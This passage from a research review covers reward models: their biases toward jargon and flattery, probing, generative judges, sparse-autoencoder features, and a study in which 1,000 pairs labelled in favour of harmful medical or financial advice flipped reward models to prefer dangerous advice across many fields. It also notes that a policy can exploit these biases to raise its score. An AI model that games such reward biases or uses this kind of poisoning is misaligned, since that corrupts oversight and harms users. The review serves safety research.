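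The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why a small preference for jargon can look large in this test. A 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.18. In ordinary data, other differences between the responses easily outweigh this advantage, but when two responses differ only in jargon, it determines which one scores higher every time. A policy under optimisation can similarly raise its score by adding jargon to an otherwise unchanged response.

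For flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, so ordinary preference training doesn't always exaggerate a bias. The reward models still disagreed with people about which flattering responses were better on 40.6% of the pairs. Prompted language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

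Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs where the losing response had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, because the models had not favoured those features too much before the training. Correcting a bias with more labels therefore requires first knowing whether the model favours the feature too much or too little. The study averages its results over the four reward models, so it can't show whether the larger base models were less biased.

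### Reward models that disagree with their own training labels

A reward model doesn't reproduce all of its training labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small, 435-million-parameter reward model before and after its developers added Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to its training data. It agreed with 57% of those labels before the addition and 74% after, so it still contradicted 26% of the labels it had trained on. GPT-4 Turbo separately judged how helpful and harmless each response was. The last column covers only pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference between the two responses.

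| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model on the pairs where the reward model never learned to match the human label. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models, though trained independently, share an underlying representation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers' view.

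This could be weak-to-strong generalisation in practice, with pretrained concepts prevailing over careless labels. But two models can also share a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in 73% of all pairs, so many of the contradicted labels may have been close to random. A small model may also fail to fit labels because it lacks the capacity, which isn't evidence that its own judgement is better. Without a check by careful human judges, we can't tell how much of the 26% is corrected mistakes and how much is new ones.

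Training on the labels moved the scores towards the intended features. Other features being equal, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But the scores were still sensitive to tone. When a language model rewrote a sample of responses in a different style while keeping the meaning, agreement with the human labels fell by three points, mostly because some responses now sounded more or less positive.

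### Which mistakes a richer base model corrects

Labeller errors can be random or systematic, with very different effects. Suppose a labeller mislabels 20% of pairs at random, so that nothing about a pair predicts whether its label is wrong. A reward model that minimises its loss will then give the intended answer in every pair a probability of 80%, and so rank every pair correctly.

Suppose the labeller prefers the response that agrees with the user whenever the user has said something false, and that this happens in 20% of pairs. The reward model minimises its loss by making the same errors, so with enough data it will be right on 80% of pairs, no better than the labeller. If half of the labeller's errors are random and half come from favouring flattery, the reward model will learn only thepattern of flattery and be right on 90% of pairs. That closes half the gap between the labeller and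 perfect accuracy, but all the remaining errors will favour flattery, which a policy can exploit.

Burns and colleagues tested this by training a student model on a teacher model's labels for science questions. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the internal features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, randomly flipped until they were no more accurate than the teacher's, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the teacher's labels, the student learned the teacher's errors but not the random ones.

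The errors were easiest to copy when the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into the question. Recovery on the language tasks then fell from about 20% to almost zero without the extra confidence term, and from about 80% to 5% with it.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the same idea for regression. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the student's misfit, which is the gap between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The guaranteed gain comes from what the student fails to fit, so a student that reproduced every label would gain nothing.

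A base model with a richer understanding of concepts should be good at correcting random label errors, because it already has the concept that the correct labels share. It also seems good at correcting mistakes specific to a weaker model that supplied the labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

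That result is unlikely to carry over to systematic human errors. Base models learn from text that people wrote, so a stronger one can probably copy flattery, jargon and popular mistakes more easily than it can copy a smaller model's quirks. Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may understate this problem.

The amount of training also matters. On the ChatGPT preference data, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It apparently learned the intended concept first and the teacher's mistakes later, as the data-quality window would predict. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have increased the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues propose having schoolchildren label the data for the strongest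 available models, which would be a more realistic test because the mistakes would be human.

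## Different ways of reading a judgement out of the same base model

A base model's concepts help a reward model only if the scoring method can use them. Researchers can get a judgement from the same network by applying a linear layer to its internal state, by using the probabilities it assigns to a response's words, or by having it write a verdict. These methods often give different judgements.

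### Linear probes on frozen models

A linear probe is the most direct test of what a base model already represents. Researchers freeze the model, record its internal states as numbers while it processes each response, and train a weighted sum of those numbers to predict which response people preferred. The probe is in effect a scalar head on a frozen network, so nearly all of its accuracy must come from the base model.

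Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried this on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs every token through the same 48 layers four times. A probe trained on 32,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons picked the preferred response in 61.5% of 8,000 unseen pairs, while choosing the longer response worked 51.8% of the time. A small neural network given the same internal states reached 64.9%. The fully trained 52-billion-parameter reward model that Sharma and colleagues examined was right on about 71% of similar pairs.

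The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a more complex evaluator, but Kirin later withdrew that figure. The evaluator compared two responses and gave a positive score if it favoured the one shown first. In every test pair, the preferred response came first, and the evaluator had learned to add about 1.26 to the score whatever the responses contained. For example, if it wrongly scored the content at −0.8, the total was still +0.46, and the test counted it as correct. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred response first and 19.2% with it second. Averaging the two orders gave 64.7%.

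The first version also reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe, which was too high. Each pair had produced two rows of data, one the exact negative of the other, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A later correction made the accuracy too low, at 56.5%. It cut long conversations off at 384 tokens, which removed the final responses from 615 test pairs. That left nothing to compare, and the test counted those pairs as errors.

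Kirin also withdrew the evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between responses rather than as a property of each one. A linear probe can't distinguish these possibilities, because applying its weights to the difference between two states gives the same result as scoring each state separately and subtracting the scores.

### Planted errors are easier to read than preferences

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, got much better results from frozen models without training on any human preferences. They trained a linear head on Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text, to score each web caption above a copy with a planted mistake, such as a red fence changed to blue. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of judgements about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. They used labelled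 data only to choose which layer to read. The best layer was always 4 to 12 layers below the top, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their probes had to predict different things. A wrong colour is a definite mistake, whereas Anthropic's labels record which of two often similar responses one person preferred. Li and colleagues found the same contrast within Multimodal RewardBench. On its general questions, their Qwen heads scored 67% to 74% on correctness labels and 61% to 64% on preference labels, and the preference scores are close to Ouro's. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on 50 language models. The probes averaged 87.9% on easy RewardBench pairs but only 55.5% on Anthropic's comparisons.

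The method of reading may matter too. Kirin used states from the end of the layer stack and averaged them over up to 384 tokens, including the conversation that both responses shared. Li and colleagues averaged over the response alone, at a middle layer. Neither study separates the effects of these choices from the effect of the labels.

The training pairs determine which of the base model's concepts affect the score, even when the base model is frozen. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different sets of planted errors, one of which was easier for a separate image-matching model to detect. The heads had almost equal accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). But on VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% at spotting invented details and 63.4% at reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

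Benchmark accuracy also did not predict which head would work best for best-of-n selection. Selecting with a head retrained on a policy's own mistakes, as identified by a program, reduced invented objects in captions by 5.1 percentage points. But that head scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two heads trained on planted errors scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

### Internal states or token probabilities

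DPO computes its implicit score without a head, from how much training has changed the probability of a response. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with a scalar head's, using the same base models, preference data and Bradley-Terry loss for both, so only the way of computing the score differed.

They first worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. If the internal states stay fixed, the change in a scalar head's score is proportional to

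state of the other response · (state of the preferred response − state of the rejected response)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred response "Yes, I agree" has the state (1, 0.2) and the rejected response "No, I disagree" has (−1, 0.2). The difference is (2, 0). An unseen response, "That matches my opinion", has the state (0.9, 0.3), so its product with the difference is 1.8 and the scalar head's score for it rises. This happens because the base model already represents the two agreeing responses similarly, although they have no words in common.

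The implicit score depends on the particular words in a response. Suppose each response is a single token, with "Yes" preferred and "No" rejected. A language model's last layer has separate weights for each token, and the loss on this pair depends only on the weights for "Yes" and "No". Training therefore doesn't change the weights for "Sure" and "Nope". Their implicit scores stay tied, and accuracy on them stays at 50%, even if the base model represents their meanings well.

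The result can be worse than chance for longer responses. Words that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability, so making the preferred wording more likely can make its synonyms less likely. Making a rejected wording less likely can also make its synonyms more likely.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of score ranked the original wordings perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases, the scalar head was still perfect, but the implicit score was right only about 2% of the time, so it almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

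The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
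| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar head generalised better than the implicit score to new wordings, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit score was almost ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their argument assumes fixed internal states, whereas these experiments trained the whole network, but the results on rewordings still matched the argument's prediction.

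They also tested the rival explanation that the implicit score does badly because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit score identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar head (98.0%). The same model couldn't produce a single correct route, so recognising good answers evidently doesn't require the ability to write them.

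### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its judgement as text. Some produce only a verdict, while others first write a critique or work through the problem. A developer can also prompt an ordinary chat model to act as a judge, with no further training.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared written critiques with a scalar head, using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the base model for both and the same training data as far as the methods allowed. The critique-writing model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for the question at hand, uses them to critique each response, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Training rewarded it when the best response got the highest score.

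| Method | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, right answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry loss | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| One written critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Sum of 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Sum of the best half of 32 critiques | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

A single critique beats the scalar head by only 1.3 points on average, but the gap varies widely between tests. Critiques scored 11 points higher on RMB but 7 points lower on questions with right answers, where written reasoning might seem most useful. The scalar head's better score on those questions must have come from knowledge Gemma had, but the critiques didn't use it.

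Sampling more critiques helps a generative model because each critique can apply different principles. Summing 32 scores also separates responses that tie on a ten-point scale. A scalar head returns the same number every time, so running it again doesn't help. On RewardBench, 32 critiques from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as a version built on a 671-billion-parameter base model. The best results came from combining the two methods, with a separate scalar model, also built on Gemma, used to select which critiques to count.

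The choice of principles also matters. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 59.1% as a prompted judge, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o that were selected because they had led GPT-4o to the right verdict. Gemma could evidently judge some of these pairs once it had suitable principles. But selecting principles this way may have favoured some that hinted at the answer, so the 68.0% could overstate Gemma's ability to judge.

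Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, found a larger benefit from reasoning. They prompt the judge to solve mathematics and coding problems itself before comparing the responses, and to write weighted criteria for other questions. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to give only the verdict and another to reason first. The reasoning version averaged 81.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the verdict-only version. The gain was 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench.

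Some of that gain could have come from outside the base model, since the reasoning version first learned from about 9,000 explanations by stronger models. But when Chen and colleagues trained a model on those explanations and then on verdicts alone, it averaged only 77.8. So most of the gain seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning when it judges, though the two versions also differed in their final training method. Raising the limit on reasoning length from 512 to 8,192 tokens further improved the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger base models also gained more from the training, which suggests that they have more understanding for it to bring out.

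Written reasoning has no consistent advantage across public models. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative reward models do not reliably beat scalar ones, and that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 64.3, behind even weak scalar models. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter judge, which examines the responses twice, averaged 84.2, against 78.8 for a scalar model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Better labels can make up much of the difference. In a table in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3 scores 82.6 on RM-Bench, while the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge that Chen and colleagues built on Qwen2.5 scores 79.1.

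A judge's written reasons also may not match its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes judges whose verdicts were inconsistent with their reasoning when training rewarded the reasoning but not the final answer. Rewarding both worked better.

### More accurate judges, weaker teachers

A judge's advantage on fixed test pairs may disappear when a policy trains against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared creative-writing judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict, all built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model's labels more often at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge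 and 803 with the reasoning judge. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions.

The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself was the problem. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge built on Qwen3, so the other verdict-only judges may have shared more of its errors than the reasoning judges did. A smaller check with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

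### Knowledge that doesn't reach the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether a wrong verdict means that the judge lacks the relevant information. They prompted 50 language models to choose between two answers, then trained probes on the same models' internal states. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. The prompted verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the two answers, while the probes were right 84.6% of the time.

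Much of that gap comes from answer length. The better answers in this test are usually shorter, so always picking the shorter one scores 79.9%, and a probe trained on the test's own labels can learn to do the same. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On pairs balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The judges' internal states therefore contained useful information that was missing from the verdicts, though much less than one would infer from the headline figures.

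| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where length predicted the labels well. They gave no real advantage on JudgeBench, on Anthropic's comparisons, or on two tests where the judge scored one answer at a time. Hidden knowledge is therefore not a general explanation for bad verdicts.

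Probes can also miss what a base model could learn to use. The Skywork scalar model built on Qwen3-8B scores 73.4 on JudgeBench after its whole network was trained on millions of pairs. And a probe can detect only what the network has already computed. A judge that hasn't yet solved a mathematics problem may not have the answer in its internal state, but it may still reach the answer by writing out the steps.

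Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the judges' internal activity. Switching off a few components reduced the bias towards one position by 33% to 54%, while switching off random ones reduced it by about 3%. Removing the part of the internal state that encodes length eliminated the length bias, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before. Correcting a known bias did not bring out the better judgement, which the probe needed human labels to find.

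Trained reward models also contain information that could help predict people's choices but that their scores don't reflect. In the scalar reward models that Mukherjee and Sitaram examined, the rank correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for scores read from a middle layer than for scores from the model's own head.

A probe trained on human labels may still be a human simulator rather than a direct translator. Most of these benchmarks don't distinguish the two, because their standard is human judgement.

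## What preference training changes inside the model

Probing a frozen base model shows which concepts it already has, but not what preference training does to them. Training might build new concepts, or keep the existing ones and change how much each affects the score. Re-weighting existing concepts would explain how a few thousand labels can produce a working reward model. It would also mean that a few bad labels on one subject could change scores on many others.

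### Splitting activity into features

A single number in a model's internal state rarely has a clear meaning, because each number helps represent many concepts. To make the state easier to interpret, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a state of about 4,000 numbers into tens of thousands of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and rebuilds the original state from the few that are not zero. Each feature has its own direction in the internal state, and researchers guess its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most.

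If the autoencoder reads the state that the scalar head uses, the score splits up in the same way:

score ≈ constant + sum over features of (strength × weight)

A feature's weight depends on how closely its direction lines up with the scalar head. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response activates the "correct calculation" feature at 3 with a weight of 0.5 and the "harmful advice" feature at 1 with a weight of −4. Together they add −2.5 to the score. If training changed the second weight to +4, they would add 5.5, and harmful responses on every subject would score higher even though the model's concept of harm had stayed the same.

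### What drove one preference model's score

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study posted on an online forum, Riggs (2024) looked for such features in a reward model built on GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Riggs used autoencoders at six layers, each with about 32,000 features, and examined the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. Riggs used a fast approximation to pick out the 300 features that seemed to affect the score most, then removed them one at a time and measured the actual change in score.

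Some features had sensible effects. Two lowered the score when a response repeated earlier text, and removing them hardly affected responses without repetition. Other features were spurious. Several penalised the parts of a web address, so a response with made-up links scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. A feature for "I don't know" lowered the score, and removing it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

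Removing features usually closed only part of the score gap between two responses. For example, responses with links still scored lower than the others after the five strongest web-address features were removed. The autoencoders may have missed some relevant features or split them into many pieces, and they worked worse in the later layers. Features that responded to film titles and famous names seemed important at first, but Riggs couldn't use them to change scores by editing the text.

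A commenter traced the web-address penalty to the labels. In 940 training pairs only the rejected response contained "https://", and in 199 only the preferred one did, so penalising links picks the preferred response in 83% of these pairs. For "I don't know" the counts were 230 and 165, a much weaker pattern. GPT-J had presumably learned from web text to recognise links, and the reward model then learned from the preference data to penalise them.

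That is the simplest form of re-weighting. Riggs proposed that most of a reward model's features come from pretraining, but called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. The study supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because it does not include the same analysis of GPT-J before preference training.

### Reward models built from existing features

A stricter test keeps the base model's features fixed and trains only the weights placed on them. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models and existing autoencoders. For each task, they chose 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They measured how far a response's internal state pointed along each of these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

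Trained on 1,000 labelled examples using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, this reward model was the most accurate of those tested on truthfulness. It also beat most of the others on two safety datasets, although the others had adjusted the base model. Existing features were therefore enough for these tasks. But the tasks were narrow, and 1,000 examples may be too few for ordinary training to build new features. The safety features could have come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

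Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, tested the idea on general preferences. They trained an autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, using states from halfway through a Llama model, and froze the part that computes feature strengths. They then trained a scalar head on those strengths with about 80,000 Skywork comparisons. The reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The score fell to 68.4 when they replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, so features learned from ordinary text helped the reward model.

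The weights mostly had sensible signs. A feature that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations had a positive weight, and one for harmful actions and advice had a negative weight. Changing the weight of a single safety feature raised the scores of safe responses to risky requests and left other scores nearly unchanged. The descriptions are rough, though, and the feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" also responded to a mild joke about sausages. This is also not a pure test of re-weighting, because the layers before the autoencoder kept training, so a feature might have come to respond to different texts.

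The labels can also change one group of features without disturbing the rest. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and identified 32 features related to safety. They used these features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, and reversed the labels of a small share of them. Reward models trained on the altered data did much worse on safety but almost as well on ordinary chat. The features came from an autoencoder trained on the reward model after preference training, so the experiment can't show whether they existed before it.

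### Features before and after training

Most direct comparisons of the same network before and after preference training use policies. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues applied six training methods to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models and gives each feature a direction in both. If a feature's two directions match, training has not changed it.

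Most features survived every method, but training also changed the direction of some, weakened others and added new ones, with effects that varied by method and model. DPO mostly changed the direction of shared features, and in Llama and Qwen this made preferred and rejected responses harder to tell apart with a linear probe. ORPO weakened many features, but it also damaged the models (Llama's score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12), so the weakening may be a sign of general harm. The crosscoder's training made it less likely to find features that only one model has, which probably raised the measured share of surviving features.

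Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, measured competition between a model's components by switching them off one at a time and recording whether a wanted behaviour became more or less likely. Some components supported the behaviour and others opposed it on the same input. DPO changed this balance considerably, but some opposing effects remained. The researchers also froze the model and trained small adjustments at a few of these components. They got results comparable to DPO's on three tasks with between 256 and 16,384 trained parameters, so much of what DPO achieves on those tasks can evidently be done with components the model already has.

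### Where in the network the preference forms

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, applies the scalar head to the internal state at every layer, not just the last. For a preferred and a rejected response, it records the first layer at which the difference between their scores reaches half its final size.

In a Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this happened 90% to 93% of the way through the network on average, for all four kinds of comparison Nadaf tested. In ArmoRM, a Llama reward model that combines 19 objectives, it happened between 64% and 78% of the way through and varied much more from pair to pair. The two models' figures are hard to compare because ArmoRM has no single scalar head, so Nadaf used the average direction of its 19 objectives.

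Earlier layers may encode the preference even if it can be read only in late layers, because they may encode it in a direction that the final head doesn't line up with. This would fit Mukherjee and Sitaram's finding that middle layers often predict human labels better than a reward model's own score. In a study of language models, *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied internal states from an instruction-tuned Llama into its pretrained version, one layer at a time. Here too the middle layers stood out, with the largest effect on which response the model gave a higher probability, but the study used only 80 response pairs and one pair of 1-billion-parameter models.

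Researchers can also break down the final score by component, which is called attribution. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the head takes a weighted sum of that total, so the contributions add up exactly to the score. In both reward models, the last layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs.

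Attribution correctly accounts for each component's contribution to the score but gives little evidence about causes. To test causes, Nadaf used activation patching, which replaces one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response and then runs the rest of the network. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, attribution ranked the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers as the largest contributors, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest effects, up to 30.31 points, came from patching the first two layers.

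Over the 64 components, the rank correlation between attribution and patching averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though with only three pairs per model. A component can add a lot to the score without being necessary, because other components can make up for its loss. A large patching effect doesn't locate the preference either, because early layers carry information about the words themselves, and replacing their output partly replaces the response that later layers process.

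In Nadaf's tests of named concepts, adding a direction for "confidence" to the Skywork model's internal state raised the score, but so did adding one for "hedging", which is nearly its opposite. The two directions probably share some general feature of a good response. An intervention can show that a direction affects the score without showing that its name is correct.

### A thousand pairs that favour harm

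Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far a change in a reward model's preferences on one subject spreads to other subjects. They took two finished reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for either medical or financial advice. In every pair, the harmful response was labelled as better.

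The harmful responses were plausible. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the sound response says a medical professional should see the child that day. A language model wrote the two responses in separate passes, and they were similar in length and hedging. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight fields of advice.

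As a control, Puri and Prakash trained other copies on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. The table shows how often each version of the Llama reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Field of the test questions | Before | Politeness control | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
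| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |

Across the seven fields absent from training, the preference for harm rose from 0% to an average of 86% after training on the medical pairs and 97% after training on the financial ones. The Qwen reward model's averages were similar, at about 90% and 95%. The original models were trained on 26 million comparisons, and a dataset about 0.004% of that size reversed their judgement of advice.

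The Llama reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 83.8 to 78.5 after training on the medical pairs and to 79.0 after training on the financial pairs. Both corrupted versions still ranked above the unmodified Qwen reward model, which scored 77.9. Accuracy in the safety category fell by 7 to 11 points for Llama and by about 12 for Qwen, but stayed above 80%. Someone choosing a reward model by its overall score could easily pick one that prefers dangerous medical advice.

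### The same pairs in a language model

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying instruction-tuned language models on the same pairs. Supervised fine-tuning used only the harmful responses, and DPO used both responses in each pair. A language model does not output a reward score, so they counted how often it gave the harmful response a higher average probability per token.

| Model and training pairs | Language model before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model |
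|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed much more, even though they began with no preference for harm. The language models' writing changed even less. An automated judge rated 1.2% to 8% of their answers to open-ended questions as misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, and none of 800 after DPO.

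Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but the two measures aren't equivalent. The probability of a response depends heavily on its wording, whereas a reward model directly scores the whole response. DPO also trains the change in probability from the starting model, but the table shows only the final probability. Measuring the change might reveal a larger shift in the DPO models.

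### Compression and rotation

The scalar head's weighted sum depends on the length of the internal state, the length of the head's list of weights, and the angle between the two:

score = length of state × length of head × cos(angle)

The score is positive when the angle between the internal state and the head is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. Training left the lengths of both almost unchanged and turned the head by less than half a degree, although the head was free to change more. The scores therefore changed because the internal states changed direction. The table gives the average angles for the Llama reward model and the scores calculated from the measured lengths and angles.

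| Version | Angle to head, sound advice | Angle to head, harmful advice | Score, sound advice | Score, harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical pairs | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial pairs | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Preference training changed the model's internal states in two ways. First, the angle between the states for sound and harmful responses to the same question shrank from 27.6° to about 4°, which moved their scores close together. This compression was just as strong in the politeness control, so harmful content didn't cause it. Second, the states rotated slightly, so that those for harmful advice ended up closer in direction to the reward head than those for sound advice. This rotation happened only after training on harmful pairs.

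The compression came first, removing 70% of the original difference in angle to the head by step 10 of the 63 training steps. At that point, the Llama reward model still scored the harmful response higher in only 3% to 8% of pairs. A further rotation of a few degrees was then enough to reverse the order.

Part of the compression may come from a penalty in the training loss on scores far from zero. In its usual form, this penalty squares the sum of the two scores in a pair and multiplies the result by a constant, here 0.01. The original Llama reward model scored sound advice at about 30, so a control pair with two sound responses would start with a penalty of about 36, probably far more than its Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty alone would pull scores towards zero, whichever response the labels favoured.

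Some reversals also happen without compression. DPO made the Llama language model favour harmful responses while the angle between the two kinds of response grew from 19° to over 50°. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that they haven't shown that compression is necessary in reward models, and suggest a run that preserves the original gap in scores.

### A general concept of harm, or something narrower

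The results suggest that the reward models already had a general concept of harmful advice, and that the new medical labels reversed its effect on the reward. None of those labels concerned electrical wiring or contracts, so if the models had learned separate rules for each field, the labels should not have affected legal advice. Puri and Prakash also cite earlier work on language models in which a narrow solution existed, but the general one achieved a lower loss for the same amount of change to the weights.

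A cruder possibility is that training taught the model to reverse its scores. The RewardBench 2 results rule out a complete reversal, because accuracy in mathematics, factuality and the other categories would have collapsed. But the model might have reversed its scores only on requests for advice. Testing it on pairs where the worse advice is harmless but rambling or off topic would help distinguish this from a reversal in how it scores harm.

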